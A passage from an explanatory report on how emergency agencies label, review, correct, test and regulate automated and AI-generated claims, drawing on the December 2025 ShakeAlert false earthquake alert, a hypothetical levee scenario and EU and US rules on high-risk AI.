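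If the system changes the figure without showing why, an officer may count the review twice, once in the higher number and again in the word "reviewed". The display should show both figures and the reason for the change, as in "22%, up from 16% after an image check". If the agency has no record of its reviewers' accuracy, the figure should stay at 16% and the label should note the review.

Human work should not automatically outrank newer machine evidence. gempa documents seismic software that ranks the latest manual description of how a fault slipped above any automatic one. That is reasonable for an earthquake that is over, because careful analysis improves with time. But a levee can fail after an officer has checked an image of it, so a check at 02:16 should not override a gauge reading from 02:25.

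### Preliminary labels on damage maps

Satellite damage maps usually have one label for the whole map. After the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar on 28 March 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab used satellite imagery of Mandalay to mark 515 buildings as 80 to 100 percent damaged and 1,524 as 20 to 80 percent damaged. The lab cautioned that the map was a preliminary guide and that people on the ground would have to verify it. UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, prints a similar notice on its damage maps.

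The notices correctly describe the maps as preliminary, and it was right to release them before a survey because rescuers needed to know where to start. But the same "preliminary" label covers all 2,039 buildings. A team inspecting 50 buildings a day would need about six weeks to visit them all, and for most of that time the map would show inspected and uninspected buildings under the same label. Marking the review status of each building would let the next team skip those already visited.

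The label should also have separate entries for "reviewed by a second analyst" and "inspected on site". Overhead images mainly show roofs, and a building whose ground floor has collapsed may still have an intact roof. Two analysts looking at the same image can therefore both wrongly judge the building undamaged.

### What an alert message can carry

The "status" field in the Common Alerting Protocol indicates how to handle a message. According to OASIS, "Actual" means that recipients can act on the alert, "Exercise" is for participants in a drill, "Test" is for everyone to disregard, and "Draft" is not yet actionable. The field doesn't record whether a person has reviewed the alert, so "Actual" can describe both an alarm that no one has seen and one that an engineer has verified.

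An agency can add its own review status in a field that the protocol reserves for local parameters. However, other agencies' software may ignore that field, and some displays show only the headline. "Not yet checked" is therefore safest in the headline, which OASIS suggests keeping to about 160 characters.

The protocol handles corrections better. Every message has a type, and an "Update" or "Cancel" message includes the sender, identifier and time of the earlier message it replaces or cancels. An expiry time is optional, and without one each recipient decides when the alert has lapsed. A levee alert could then disappear from one county's map after an hour but stay on its neighbour's until morning.

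"Cancel" has also caused some confusion, because it could mean that the danger has passed or that there never was any. A responder needs to know which, because a road that really flooded may have washed out underneath. OASIS has a proposal on file to define "Cancel" as the repudiation of a false alarm. OASIS's *CAP issue status as of 2015-05-22* (2015) records a plan to tie the term to the standard's false-alarm scenario and to recommend an explanation in the note. The protocol already offers "AllClear" as a recommended response for a danger that has passed.

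### The earthquake that did not happen

On 4 December 2025, at about 8:06 in the morning, phones across northern California and western Nevada received an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert came from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early warning system, which detects earthquakes automatically with ground sensors. The false alert shows what happens when a machine's claim reaches the public before any person has seen it, but it is not evidence about how chatbots fail, because no language model was involved.

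USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary analysis, explains that the processing centre misread data from five seismometers near the state border as one earthquake. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the data centres had malfunctioned. The fourth was itself faulty, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The agreement between the five stations was weaker evidence than it looked because three of them shared one fault, much as the four posts about Mill Road shared one video.

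The software has safeguards against such signals, but they were not enough. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory that helps run the system, told the New York Times that it should have discarded the bad data. Faulty transmission equipment had already caused a similar problem in February 2011, when software at the University of Utah reported many false earthquakes around Yellowstone, according to USGS.

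The alert went out through the government's Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. Nobody could have reviewed it first. ShakeAlert's automatic summary (2025) puts the first message at 8:07:09, a minute later than most accounts. It predicted that the shaking would reach Carson City about 7 seconds after the message and Reno after about 12. In several earlier false alarms on the USGS list, seismologists took 4 to 15 minutes to cancel the report.

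Recipients could not tell this alert from a good one. A year earlier, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake had struck about 60 kilometres from Carson City. ShakeAlert (2024) records that the system sent its first message 16.3 seconds after that earthquake began, with the right magnitude and a location about 5 kilometres off. The summary of the false event had blank fields where a location from the national seismic catalogue would go. An expert might have noticed, but the summary appeared five minutes after the alert.

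### When action has to come before review

Acting first is reasonable when a delay would do more harm than a false alarm. Here, people only have to get under a table for a few seconds, and a warning held for a seismologist's review would arrive after the shaking. The record also supports the policy. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* quotes the MyShake team's count of more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and a ShakeAlert official called this the first alert of its kind for an earthquake that had not occurred. The count leaves out earthquakes for which people should have been warned but weren't, and it doesn't show how many of the real alerts reached people who felt nothing.

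USGS's *Why do some earthquakes disappear from the map/list?* explains that, in the agency's experience, tighter quality standards also hold back reports of real earthquakes. After the false alert, engineers temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from the system. This prevented a repeat but could also have slowed detection of a real earthquake there.

First estimates of a real earthquake's magnitude are often wrong too, either too low or too high. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, a study of the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, found that the system first estimated it at 5.6. In June 2026, the system overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, and the alert reached phones in Reno, more than 180 miles away. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, Palma (2026) quotes Christie Rowe, director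 of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, as preferring an alert followed by little or no shaking to a missed one. The right state for both first estimates was "superseded", because the earthquakes were real and only their size was wrong, whereas the December 2025 alert had to be withdrawn.

An agency can apply the same reasoning to the levee by writing a rule in advance. The rule could let the officer send a crew before anyone has checked the automatic claim, but require a check before an evacuation unless waiting would be too dangerous.

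### What a correction must do

The US Geological Survey removed the false earthquake from its website within several minutes, according to KION (2025). SFist (2025) reports that the agency posted a public correction on X at 8:45, 39 minutes after the alert. The MyShake team's statement followed at 9:55. It is unclear whether the phones that had sounded the alarm received a cancellation. Someone who had heard the alarm and didn't follow the agency on social media might have learned of the mistake only from the news.

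Meanwhile, at least one television station, KTVU, had reported the earthquake. Sierra Daily News' *Magnitude 5.9 Earthquake Strikes Near Carson City Nevada Causing Strong Shaking* (2025) copied an automated report from another site and described "dangerous ground shaking" that had not occurred. It warned that the magnitude and depth might change, but not that the earthquake itself might be false. It also promised automatic updates from the original site, but these would not appear on a copied page, and the copy had no correction. Five members of Congress wrote to the agency that the alert had confused emergency managers as well as the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

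Deleting a record does not remove these copies. In March 2026, the automatic system listed several small earthquakes in California that had not happened. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) found that the Sacramento Bee still had a bot-fed report of a magnitude 3.7 earthquake that no longer appeared on the official site. Readers also cannot tell whether a missing entry means a withdrawn event or a broken link. The USGS practice of leaving a note on a deleted event's page is better, particularly when the note gives the reason.

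Corrections can fail to reach the people who received the original report. USGS describes two such cases. In May 2015, a duty seismologist quickly deleted several false earthquakes in California, but a software fault kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers. In August 2011, an analyst accidentally deleted a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake near San Leandro, and the software sent a deletion notice to every subscriber who had received the original report. Staff restored the web page about 40 minutes later, but subscribers received no update because the system sent one only when the magnitude changed significantly. Any change of review state should therefore trigger a notice, even if every number in the record stays the same.

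Lyon County, where the false alert had placed the earthquake, issued the most useful correction. Its statement, published by 2 News Nevada (2025), identified the alert by time and magnitude, called it false, told residents there was no hazard and asked them not to call 911. The agency's post on X covered the first two points but did not tell anyone what to do. A correction should also go out through every channel that carried the original. The alerting standard's false-alarm scenario falls short of this because highway signs only return to normal, and a driver who saw the warning an hour earlier would not learn from a blank sign that it was false.

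### Withdrawing the levee claim

At Mill Road, several people would have heard of the possible breach by the time the crew reached the levee. The following timeline adds invented steps and recipients to the example:

| Time | What happens | State of the breach claim |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The system sends "possible levee breach" to the duty officer | Automatic |
| 02:11 | The officer sends a crew and tells them by radio that the claim comes from one satellite image | Automatic |
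| 02:13 | The officer plays the call and opens the image | Under review |
| 02:16 | The officer records both checks. The chance stays at 16 percent | Reviewed: call and image only |
| 02:18 | The officer telephones the official who can order an evacuation | Reviewed: call and image only |
| 02:20 | The officer sends the dispatcher a one-line text | Reviewed: call and image only |
| 02:24 | The official texts a shelter manager: "Levee breach at Mill Road, get the school ready" | Unchanged in the system, lost in the text |
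| 02:31 | The crew reports an intact levee and a blocked drainage pipe | Withdrawn |

The other claims change at the same time. The crew has seen the water on the road, so that claim becomes "confirmed by independent evidence". "Cause unknown" is marked "superseded" and replaced with "blocked drainage pipe". The evacuation plan depended on the breach, so the system should flag the plan and the draft warning for the officer to withdraw as well. Cancelling the whole message would be a mistake, because drivers still need to know about the water.

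If the crew had found the levee intact while a resident insisted on a gap further upstream, the right state at 02:31 would have been "disputed". The crew's finding applies only to the section they inspected, at the time they inspected it. If the river kept rising and a new report arrived at 05:00, the officer should treat it as a new claim and not dismiss it because the earlier one was withdrawn.

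The correction could read:

> **Withdrawn at 02:31:** possible levee breach at Mill Road (MR-2, sent 02:10). A crew found the levee intact. A blocked drainage pipe flooded the road. **Do now:** stop preparing to evacuate Zone 4. Keep traffic off Mill Road, which is still under water. **Pass this on** to anyone you told, and reply "received".

For a phone that shows only a headline, "WITHDRAWN: no levee breach at Mill Road. Stop evacuation prep. Road still flooded" is enough.

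The system can send the correction to the dispatcher, and the officer can telephone the official, since someone woken by a call may not look at a screen. The shelter manager is harder to reach because the system has no record of the official's text to them. Unless the official passes on the correction, volunteers may keep unlocking the school. Asking each recipient to reply shows the officer who has not yet heard, but it misses anyone the system has no record of.

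The official's text also dropped "possible", the source and the review state, much as the Chinese ship report had lost its origin. People in a hurry shorten messages, and no format will stop them altogether. A ready-made short version helps, because copying it takes less effort than writing a new one. It should put the review state in the same phrase as the claim, as in "unchecked report of levee breach", because a separate tag at the end is the first thing people cut. An expiry time in the text, such as "valid until 02:40", gives the shelter manager a reason to ask for an update even if no correction arrives.

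### How a queue turns review into approval

Mill Road involved one alarming claim on a quiet night. In a large storm the system may produce a claim every minute. At 1.8 minutes per claim, the pace of the medical-summary readers who had links, one officer can check about 33 claims an hour. The queue would then grow by 27 claims an hour and reach 216 by the end of an eight-hour shift, about six and a half hours of work.

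The officer can keep up only by spending a minute or less on each claim, and the quickest way to do that is to press "approve". This will usually seem to work, because if 9 claims in 100 lack support, an officer who approves everything is right 91 times in 100, and the errors may not surface until much later. The habit adds to automation bias and makes the records worse, because each unsupported claim now has a person's name on it. Such approvals also may not count as human oversight under the law.

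A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers are approving claims without checking them, since most claims may be sound. Supervisors can learn more from how long reviewers spend on each claim and whether they open the evidence. A median of four seconds for claims that rest on a two-minute recording would show that reviewers are not checking them. The software should also let the officer leave a claim as "automatic" without a penalty. If the officer can clear the screen only by approving or rejecting claims, they will approve claims that nobody has checked.

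The better remedy is to review fewer claims and choose them well. The value of checking a claim depends on how likely the check is to change what the agency does, how much loss that would avoid, and how many minutes it takes. With invented figures for three claims:

| Claim | Chance that a check changes the action | Loss avoided if it does | Minutes | Units saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
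| Possible levee breach | 30% | 2 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Side street blocked | 5% | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Zone 4 has 1,200 residents | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The levee comes first even though it takes the longest to check. If claims were sorted by the system's own confidence, with the least certain first, a vague report about a blocked drain might come before the levee, and a confident error about a hospital would be at the bottom of the list.

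Nobody will do this arithmetic during a storm, so the agency should turn it into a rule beforehand. A workable rule is to review threats to life first, in order of how soon a decision is due, and then claims that would trigger an action that is hard to undo. Claims that lead only to a small, reversible step can be used without review if they are clearly labelled as unreviewed. A claim whose evidence will be out of date before anyone can review it should leave the queue, unless it describes a threat to life, in which case someone should ask for fresh evidence.

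The rule will sometimes be wrong about which claims are harmless, so a reviewer should also check a few low-priority claims at random, perhaps one in twenty. Any claims still unchecked at the end of the shift should go to the next officer labelled "automatic", with the age of each claim displayed.

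## Testing the display and meeting legal duties

The levee message was originally two sentences and is now a screen with a probability, a description of the evidence, links and a review state. Much of this design is based on judgement, so an agency should test whether it improves its own operators' decisions. Testing is safest if it starts with past emergencies, where an error harms nobody, and ends with live use.

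| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past emergencies | Whether the system's claims were supported, well calibrated and early enough to matter | How operators would have reacted |
| Exercise with planted errors | How often operators accept wrong assessments and reject right ones | How they behave when errors are rare and the danger is real |
| Silent running beside existing practice | Whether the system copes with live data, delays and outages | Whether seeing its output would have changed a decision |
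| Monitored live use | Whether performance lasts, and which errors reach operators | How often very rare failures occur |

### Replaying past emergencies

In a replay, the system receives the calls, images and gauge readings from a past emergency in the order they reached the agency. Testers then compare its assessments with what the agency later learned. A satellite image taken at 01:40 but delivered at 02:00 belongs in the replay at 02:00, because nobody could have used it earlier.

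The model itself can also introduce hindsight. If a language model's training data included news stories about a famous flood, its output may reproduce the reported breach rather than predict it. Testers can reduce this risk by choosing little-known events, or events more recent than the training data. They should also include nights when nothing happened, because a replay of only disasters cannot reveal false alarms.

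Each case needs several runs. When Yorke ran an unchanged setup five times on 1,200 parliamentary questions, 5.4 percent of the questions received a different label at least once. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose scoring consistency by the probability that k separate runs are all correct. If c of n runs were correct, the estimate is

> C(c, k) / C(n, k)

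where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a system is right in 9 of 10 runs, the chance that five of those runs are all right is 126 / 252, or 50 percent. A duty officer sees only one run and cannot tell whether it is the odd one out.

Testers should keep the difficult cases. Yorke's main setup matched the human coders on 69.6 percent of questions. That rose to 79.0 percent when she removed every question on which her eight setups disagreed, although the labels had not changed. An agency that excludes confusing calls from its replay will get a similar rise in its test score without any improvement in the system.

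### A readiness protocol for satellite analysis

Angelidis and colleagues have proposed a full sequence of tests for AI agents that analyse satellite images. These agents are language models that choose and run image-analysis tools by themselves. The sequence has five stages:

1. The agent answers benchmark questions, including some that the images cannot answer, for example because cloud covers the area.
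2. It replays archived emergencies, and testers compare its maps with those that analysts delivered at the time.
3. It runs during live events, but nobody releases its output.
4. Its maps enter the mapping service's normal quality control.
5. It works without approval, but only on minor tasks such as screening out cloudy images.

An agent moves up after passing a stage and down after failing one. The emergency service sets the pass marks.

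The proposal responds to gaps in existing tests. Of the 12 sets of benchmark results that Angelidis and colleagues examined, only one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks and none measured calibration. On a disaster-focused benchmark, the best agent fell further behind an expert's sequence of steps on long tasks, trailing by 7 percentage points when a task needed two or three tool calls and by 56 points when it needed 11 or more.

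Models that did well on solvable tasks also did not reliably abstain from unsolvable ones. On another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but correctly declined only 17 percent of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini declined 90 percent. Both are 2025 models, so the percentages are dated, but the difference is a good reason to test abstention separately from accuracy.

Angelidis and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports only assistive roles, such as finding images and drafting maps for an analyst to edit. They found no published replay or silent-running study of such an agent, so the protocol is untried. An agent passes the protocol's fourth stage if quality control rejects few of its maps, but it would also pass if reviewers approved everything. Testers can tell good maps from inattentive reviewers only by checking whether reviewers catch errors that the testers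 already know about.

### Exercises with planted errors

An exercise should put real operators at their usual desks, with phones ringing and under time pressure. Testers should plant realistic errors, such as a cause that no source supports, one video counted as four reports, an out-of-date gauge reading, or a flood that the system fails to mention. They should also include some surprising warnings that are correct. The person running the exercise should not know which assessments are wrong, because their tone of voice can give the answer away.

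A test comparing an old display with a new one should have each operator use both, with different scenarios of similar difficulty. Half the operators should start with the old display and half with the new one, so that practice does not favour either.

Testers should record operators who check an assessment before acting on it as "checked first", because sending a crew to inspect the levee is a sound response to both a true and a false report of a breach. They should count an assessment as accepted only when the operator acts on it without checking or passes it on as fact. Every test message also needs to include the word "exercise", because a false report of a breach could cause a real evacuation if it reached the public.

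Any exercise distorts the results in two ways. Operators who know someone is watching will probably check more than usual, and planted errors are more common in exercises than real errors are in normal work. Small agencies also struggle to collect enough decisions. If an operator handles 20 assessments in a session, 400 decisions take 20 sessions, so neighbouring counties may need to pool their staff.

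In the best-known recent exercises on AI in emergency operations centres, participants designed imaginary tools but did not test a display. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) held the three exercises in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle in spring 2025, for emergency managers and staff from fire services, police, utilities and hospitals. *Emergency Operations Center of the Future Technology Exercises* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants identified problems in their work and then built the tools from cards that described capabilities, interfaces and methods of control. They also discussed how each tool might cause harm. The exercises concerned mitigation, the long-term work of reducing risk, and produced 13 descriptions of possible technologies.

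They are therefore evidence of what practitioners want and fear, though most of those practitioners had already shown an interest in the programme. Participants feared that staff would rely too much on AI, for example by sending out automatically drafted alerts without vetting them. They compared a good AI tool to a capable intern whose work a supervisor reviews before it takes effect. Their most common reason for rejecting a tool was that staff would not know how to use it, and they expected people to be hesitant about tools used only during emergencies.

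These concerns suggest measures for a proper test, such as whether an officer who last used the display three months ago can still find the evidence. A test could also settle whether the tool should wait for the user to request information, as one group in Boulder wanted, or select and push it, as the overall conclusions favour.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Two rates describe how well operators distinguish right assessments from wrong ones:

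> Over-reliance rate = wrong assessments accepted / all wrong assessments
>
> Under-reliance rate = right assessments rejected / all right assessments

Suppose that operators in an exercise judge 400 assessments with each display, of which 120 are wrong and 280 are right, and must accept or reject each one:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessments accepted | 36 of 120 (30%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |
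| Right assessments rejected | 42 of 280 (15%) | 70 of 280 (25%) |
| Total errors | 78 | 88 |
| Total cost, if accepting a wrong assessment costs 5 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 222 | 160 |

The new display halves over-reliance, cutting acceptances of wrong assessments from 36 to 18, but it raises rejections of right ones from 42 to 70, so total errors increase from 78 to 88. It is still the better choice if accepting a wrong assessment is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, because the weighted total falls from 222 (36 × 5 + 42) to 160 (18 × 5 + 70). The new display is better whenever accepting a wrong assessment is more than about 1.6 times (28 / 18) as bad as rejecting a right one.

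A five-to-one ratio might suit reports that a road is safe, where accepting a wrong one sends an ambulance into floodwater, but it does not suit levee warnings. In the earlier evacuation example, an unnecessary evacuation meant a loss of 2 units, while ignoring a real flood meant a loss of 18 units more than evacuating. With those values, the total loss is 36 × 2 + 42 × 18 = 828 units for the old display and 18 × 2 + 70 × 18 = 1,296 for the new one. The new display performs better for road reports but much worse for warnings of danger, so an agency should calculate the result separately for each kind of assessment.

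The share of planted errors also matters. In this exercise 30 percent of assessments were wrong. If only 9 percent are wrong in live use and operators keep the same habits, the weighted total of operator mistakes over 400 assessments would be about 109 with the old display and 118 with the new one, even at five to one. The new display does better only if more than about 12 percent of assessments are wrong. Operators' habits may also change, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

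The 15-point fall in over-reliance is also uncertain because of chance. Even if all the decisions were independent, the true fall could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 25 points. Decisions by the same operator tend to resemble one another, which widens the range.

If a system completes 60 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a system that fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in 60 trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 4.9 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure. Sixty assessments from a single storm do not count as 60 independent trials, because one faulty gauge could affect them all.

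### Running silently beside existing practice

In the next stage, the system runs on live data, but no one who makes decisions sees its output. Someone away from the operations desk compares its assessments with the staff's own and with what happened. This reveals problems that don't show up in archived data, such as late images and feeds that drop out in heavy rain. Angelidis and colleagues would also measure how often the agent abstains usefully and how much analyst time it might save.

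The AI's agreement with staff is only a rough measure of its accuracy, since both can make the same mistake. A trial held in a quiet season may also provide little evidence. In a county that averages one serious flood a year, a three-month trial has only about a one in five chance of including one.

The agency also needs a rule for when the hidden system reports a threat to life, such as a failing levee, that nobody else has noticed. The observer should telephone the duty officer, describe the evidence and record that the trial influenced a decision. The trial loses one data point, but that is better than withholding a warning.

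### Monitoring live use

Live use should begin with assessments that lead to small, reversible steps. The agency can still make a fair comparison at this stage, as Copenhagen's ambulance service did when it showed cardiac-arrest alerts for a random selection of calls. For each assessment, the system should log:

- the text exactly as the operator saw it, with its probability, evidence links and review state
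- the calls, images and readings available at that moment, and any conclusion the system withheld
- the exact model version, prompt and settings
- which evidence the operator opened, and for how long
- what the operator decided, when, and any change to the wording
- what proved to be true, including for assessments that nobody acted on
- outages, delays and corrections, and who received them

Yorke's study shows how easily such records disappear. She lost the raw outputs of her first experiment when a cloud environment was deleted. She had also requested the model by its general name instead of a dated version, so she could not separate the effect of her settings from changes to the model over the following five months.

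PNNL's participants said reviews after an incident usually lack information from the first 24 hours. They wanted a tool that starts collecting it immediately, but warned that decision-makers might speak less openly if the tool recorded their conversations. Logging on-screen activity captures most of what a review needs without recording conversations.

Software might eventually detect over-reliance as it happens. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates how far a user trusts it, mainly from how often the user accepts its answers, and compares this with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. A large gap triggers a warning. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust where it was tried. But the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark and relied on an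 observer's judgement, and the warnings were meant to become more sensitive at higher stakes but did not. For now, an emergency agency will learn more from planted errors.

### When to return to manual work

The agency should decide in advance what will make it stop using the system, because nobody will want to argue about it during a flood. These triggers are examples:

| Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|
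| The network or a main data feed fails | Every assessment that depends on it |
| The vendor changes the model | Live use, until the system passes the replay again |
| The system misses a threat to life | Reliance on that kind of assessment, until someone finds the cause |
| A random check of 100 claims finds 16 unsupported, when 9 is normal | Use without a full review |
| Conditions fall outside the system's record | Display of probabilities |
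| Reviewers cannot keep up with threats to life | Low-priority assessments |

The figure of 16 allows for chance variation. If the true rate were still 9 percent, the chance of finding 16 or more in a check of 100 claims would be less than 2 percent.

Testers should prepare most for lost connections. Jensen and colleagues found that most AI products for emergency management stop working without the internet, and that one in five depends on another product. Manual skills may also have faded, as they did among the endoscopists who had grown used to AI assistance. Testers should therefore switch the system off without warning halfway through an exercise and see whether staff can still find the gauge readings and plot them on a map. The duty officer should be able to switch the system off alone but need a second person and a stated reason to switch it back on.

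### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems more strictly than any others it permits. These include AI for evaluating or classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) give examples, but the guidelines are not binding and a final version could differ.

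| Tool | High-risk as an emergency tool? |
|---|---|
| Program that sorts emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
| Wildfire model that recommends where to send crews | Yes |
| Program that ranks patients in an emergency department | Yes |
| Program that transcribes calls and picks out keywords | No |
| Flood or wildfire forecast with no role in dispatch | No |

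The listening assistant is high-risk even though the call taker makes the decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change.

If the county were in the EU, the Mill Road system would be a borderline case, but it would probably fall inside the category because its display recommends sending a crew, much as the wildfire model does. A levee alert based on satellite images otherwise resembles a forecast, and forecasts are outside the category unless their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. A vendor could try to avoid the rules by removing the "Next step" line, but that would make the display less useful to the officer.

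Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since the students in Skitka's study made as many errors with the word "Verify" beside every instruction as without it.

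Agencies that use a high-risk system must monitor it, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk requirements had been due to apply that August. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. A triage program that counts as a medical device may fall under the later date.

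Systems already on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the exemption for public authorities is temporary. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gave the authorities' deadline as 2 August 2030. The amendment was not yet final, so a public dispatch centre should confirm the date in the amended Act.

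### Duties under US federal rules

The main US federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services.

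A federal agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and a way to fail safely, offer a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

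The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it covers the Federal Emergency Management Agency but not a county duty officer. It excludes national security systems, which may well include whatever tool produced the false report about the Chinese ship. Limited pilot projects can be exempt under certain conditions. The memorandum usually won't cover tools that take meeting notes or draft routine correspondence, because no safety decision depends mainly on their output.

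That last boundary can shift without any change to the software. If tired officers begin to rely on a summary tool to decide when to order evacuations, its output has become a principal basis for those decisions, even if the manual describes it differently. Records of how operators use the tool can reveal a shift that its product description would not show.

### The objection to human oversight rules

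Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight often assume abilities that reviewers have not been shown to have. He says such rules can make matters worse, because having a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame to someone who had little chance of catching the fault. Much of the evidence on automation bias supports him. Trained physicians followed a chatbot's planted errors, and pairs of students missed as many failures as students working alone.

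Angelidis and colleagues argue that reviewers can check only what the system shows them, so without uncertainty and evidence, oversight of a long chain of steps becomes rubber-stamping. Better evidence can make a large difference, as it did for the readers who caught far more errors in medical summaries once they had links. But those readers had a specific question to answer, unlike an officer with 30 claims in a queue.

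Reviewers can also gather information that the system lacks. The satellite image could not show whether the Mill Road levee had breached, but the crew found out in 21 minutes. This is a good argument for oversight of evacuations and damage surveys, but it does not apply to earthquake alerts, which go out before anyone can check.

Others defend oversight because someone has to answer for the decision. This justifies naming a responsible person, but being responsible does not ensure that the person will catch errors. The experiment in which pilots were told they would be held accountable gives little reason to expect that they will.

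Green would require agencies, before they adopt a system, to produce evidence that their proposed oversight will work. Current rules only partly require this. In 37 UK and EU policy documents, Yorke found that testing and oversight were expected throughout, but that providers and public bodies had considerable freedom to choose the measures and pass marks. An agency can go further by publishing its over-reliance rate from exercises with planted errors. If its reviewers still accept 15 percent of wrong assessments, as they did with the new display in the example, the agency should not let one reviewer's approval start an evacuation when there is time to send a crew.
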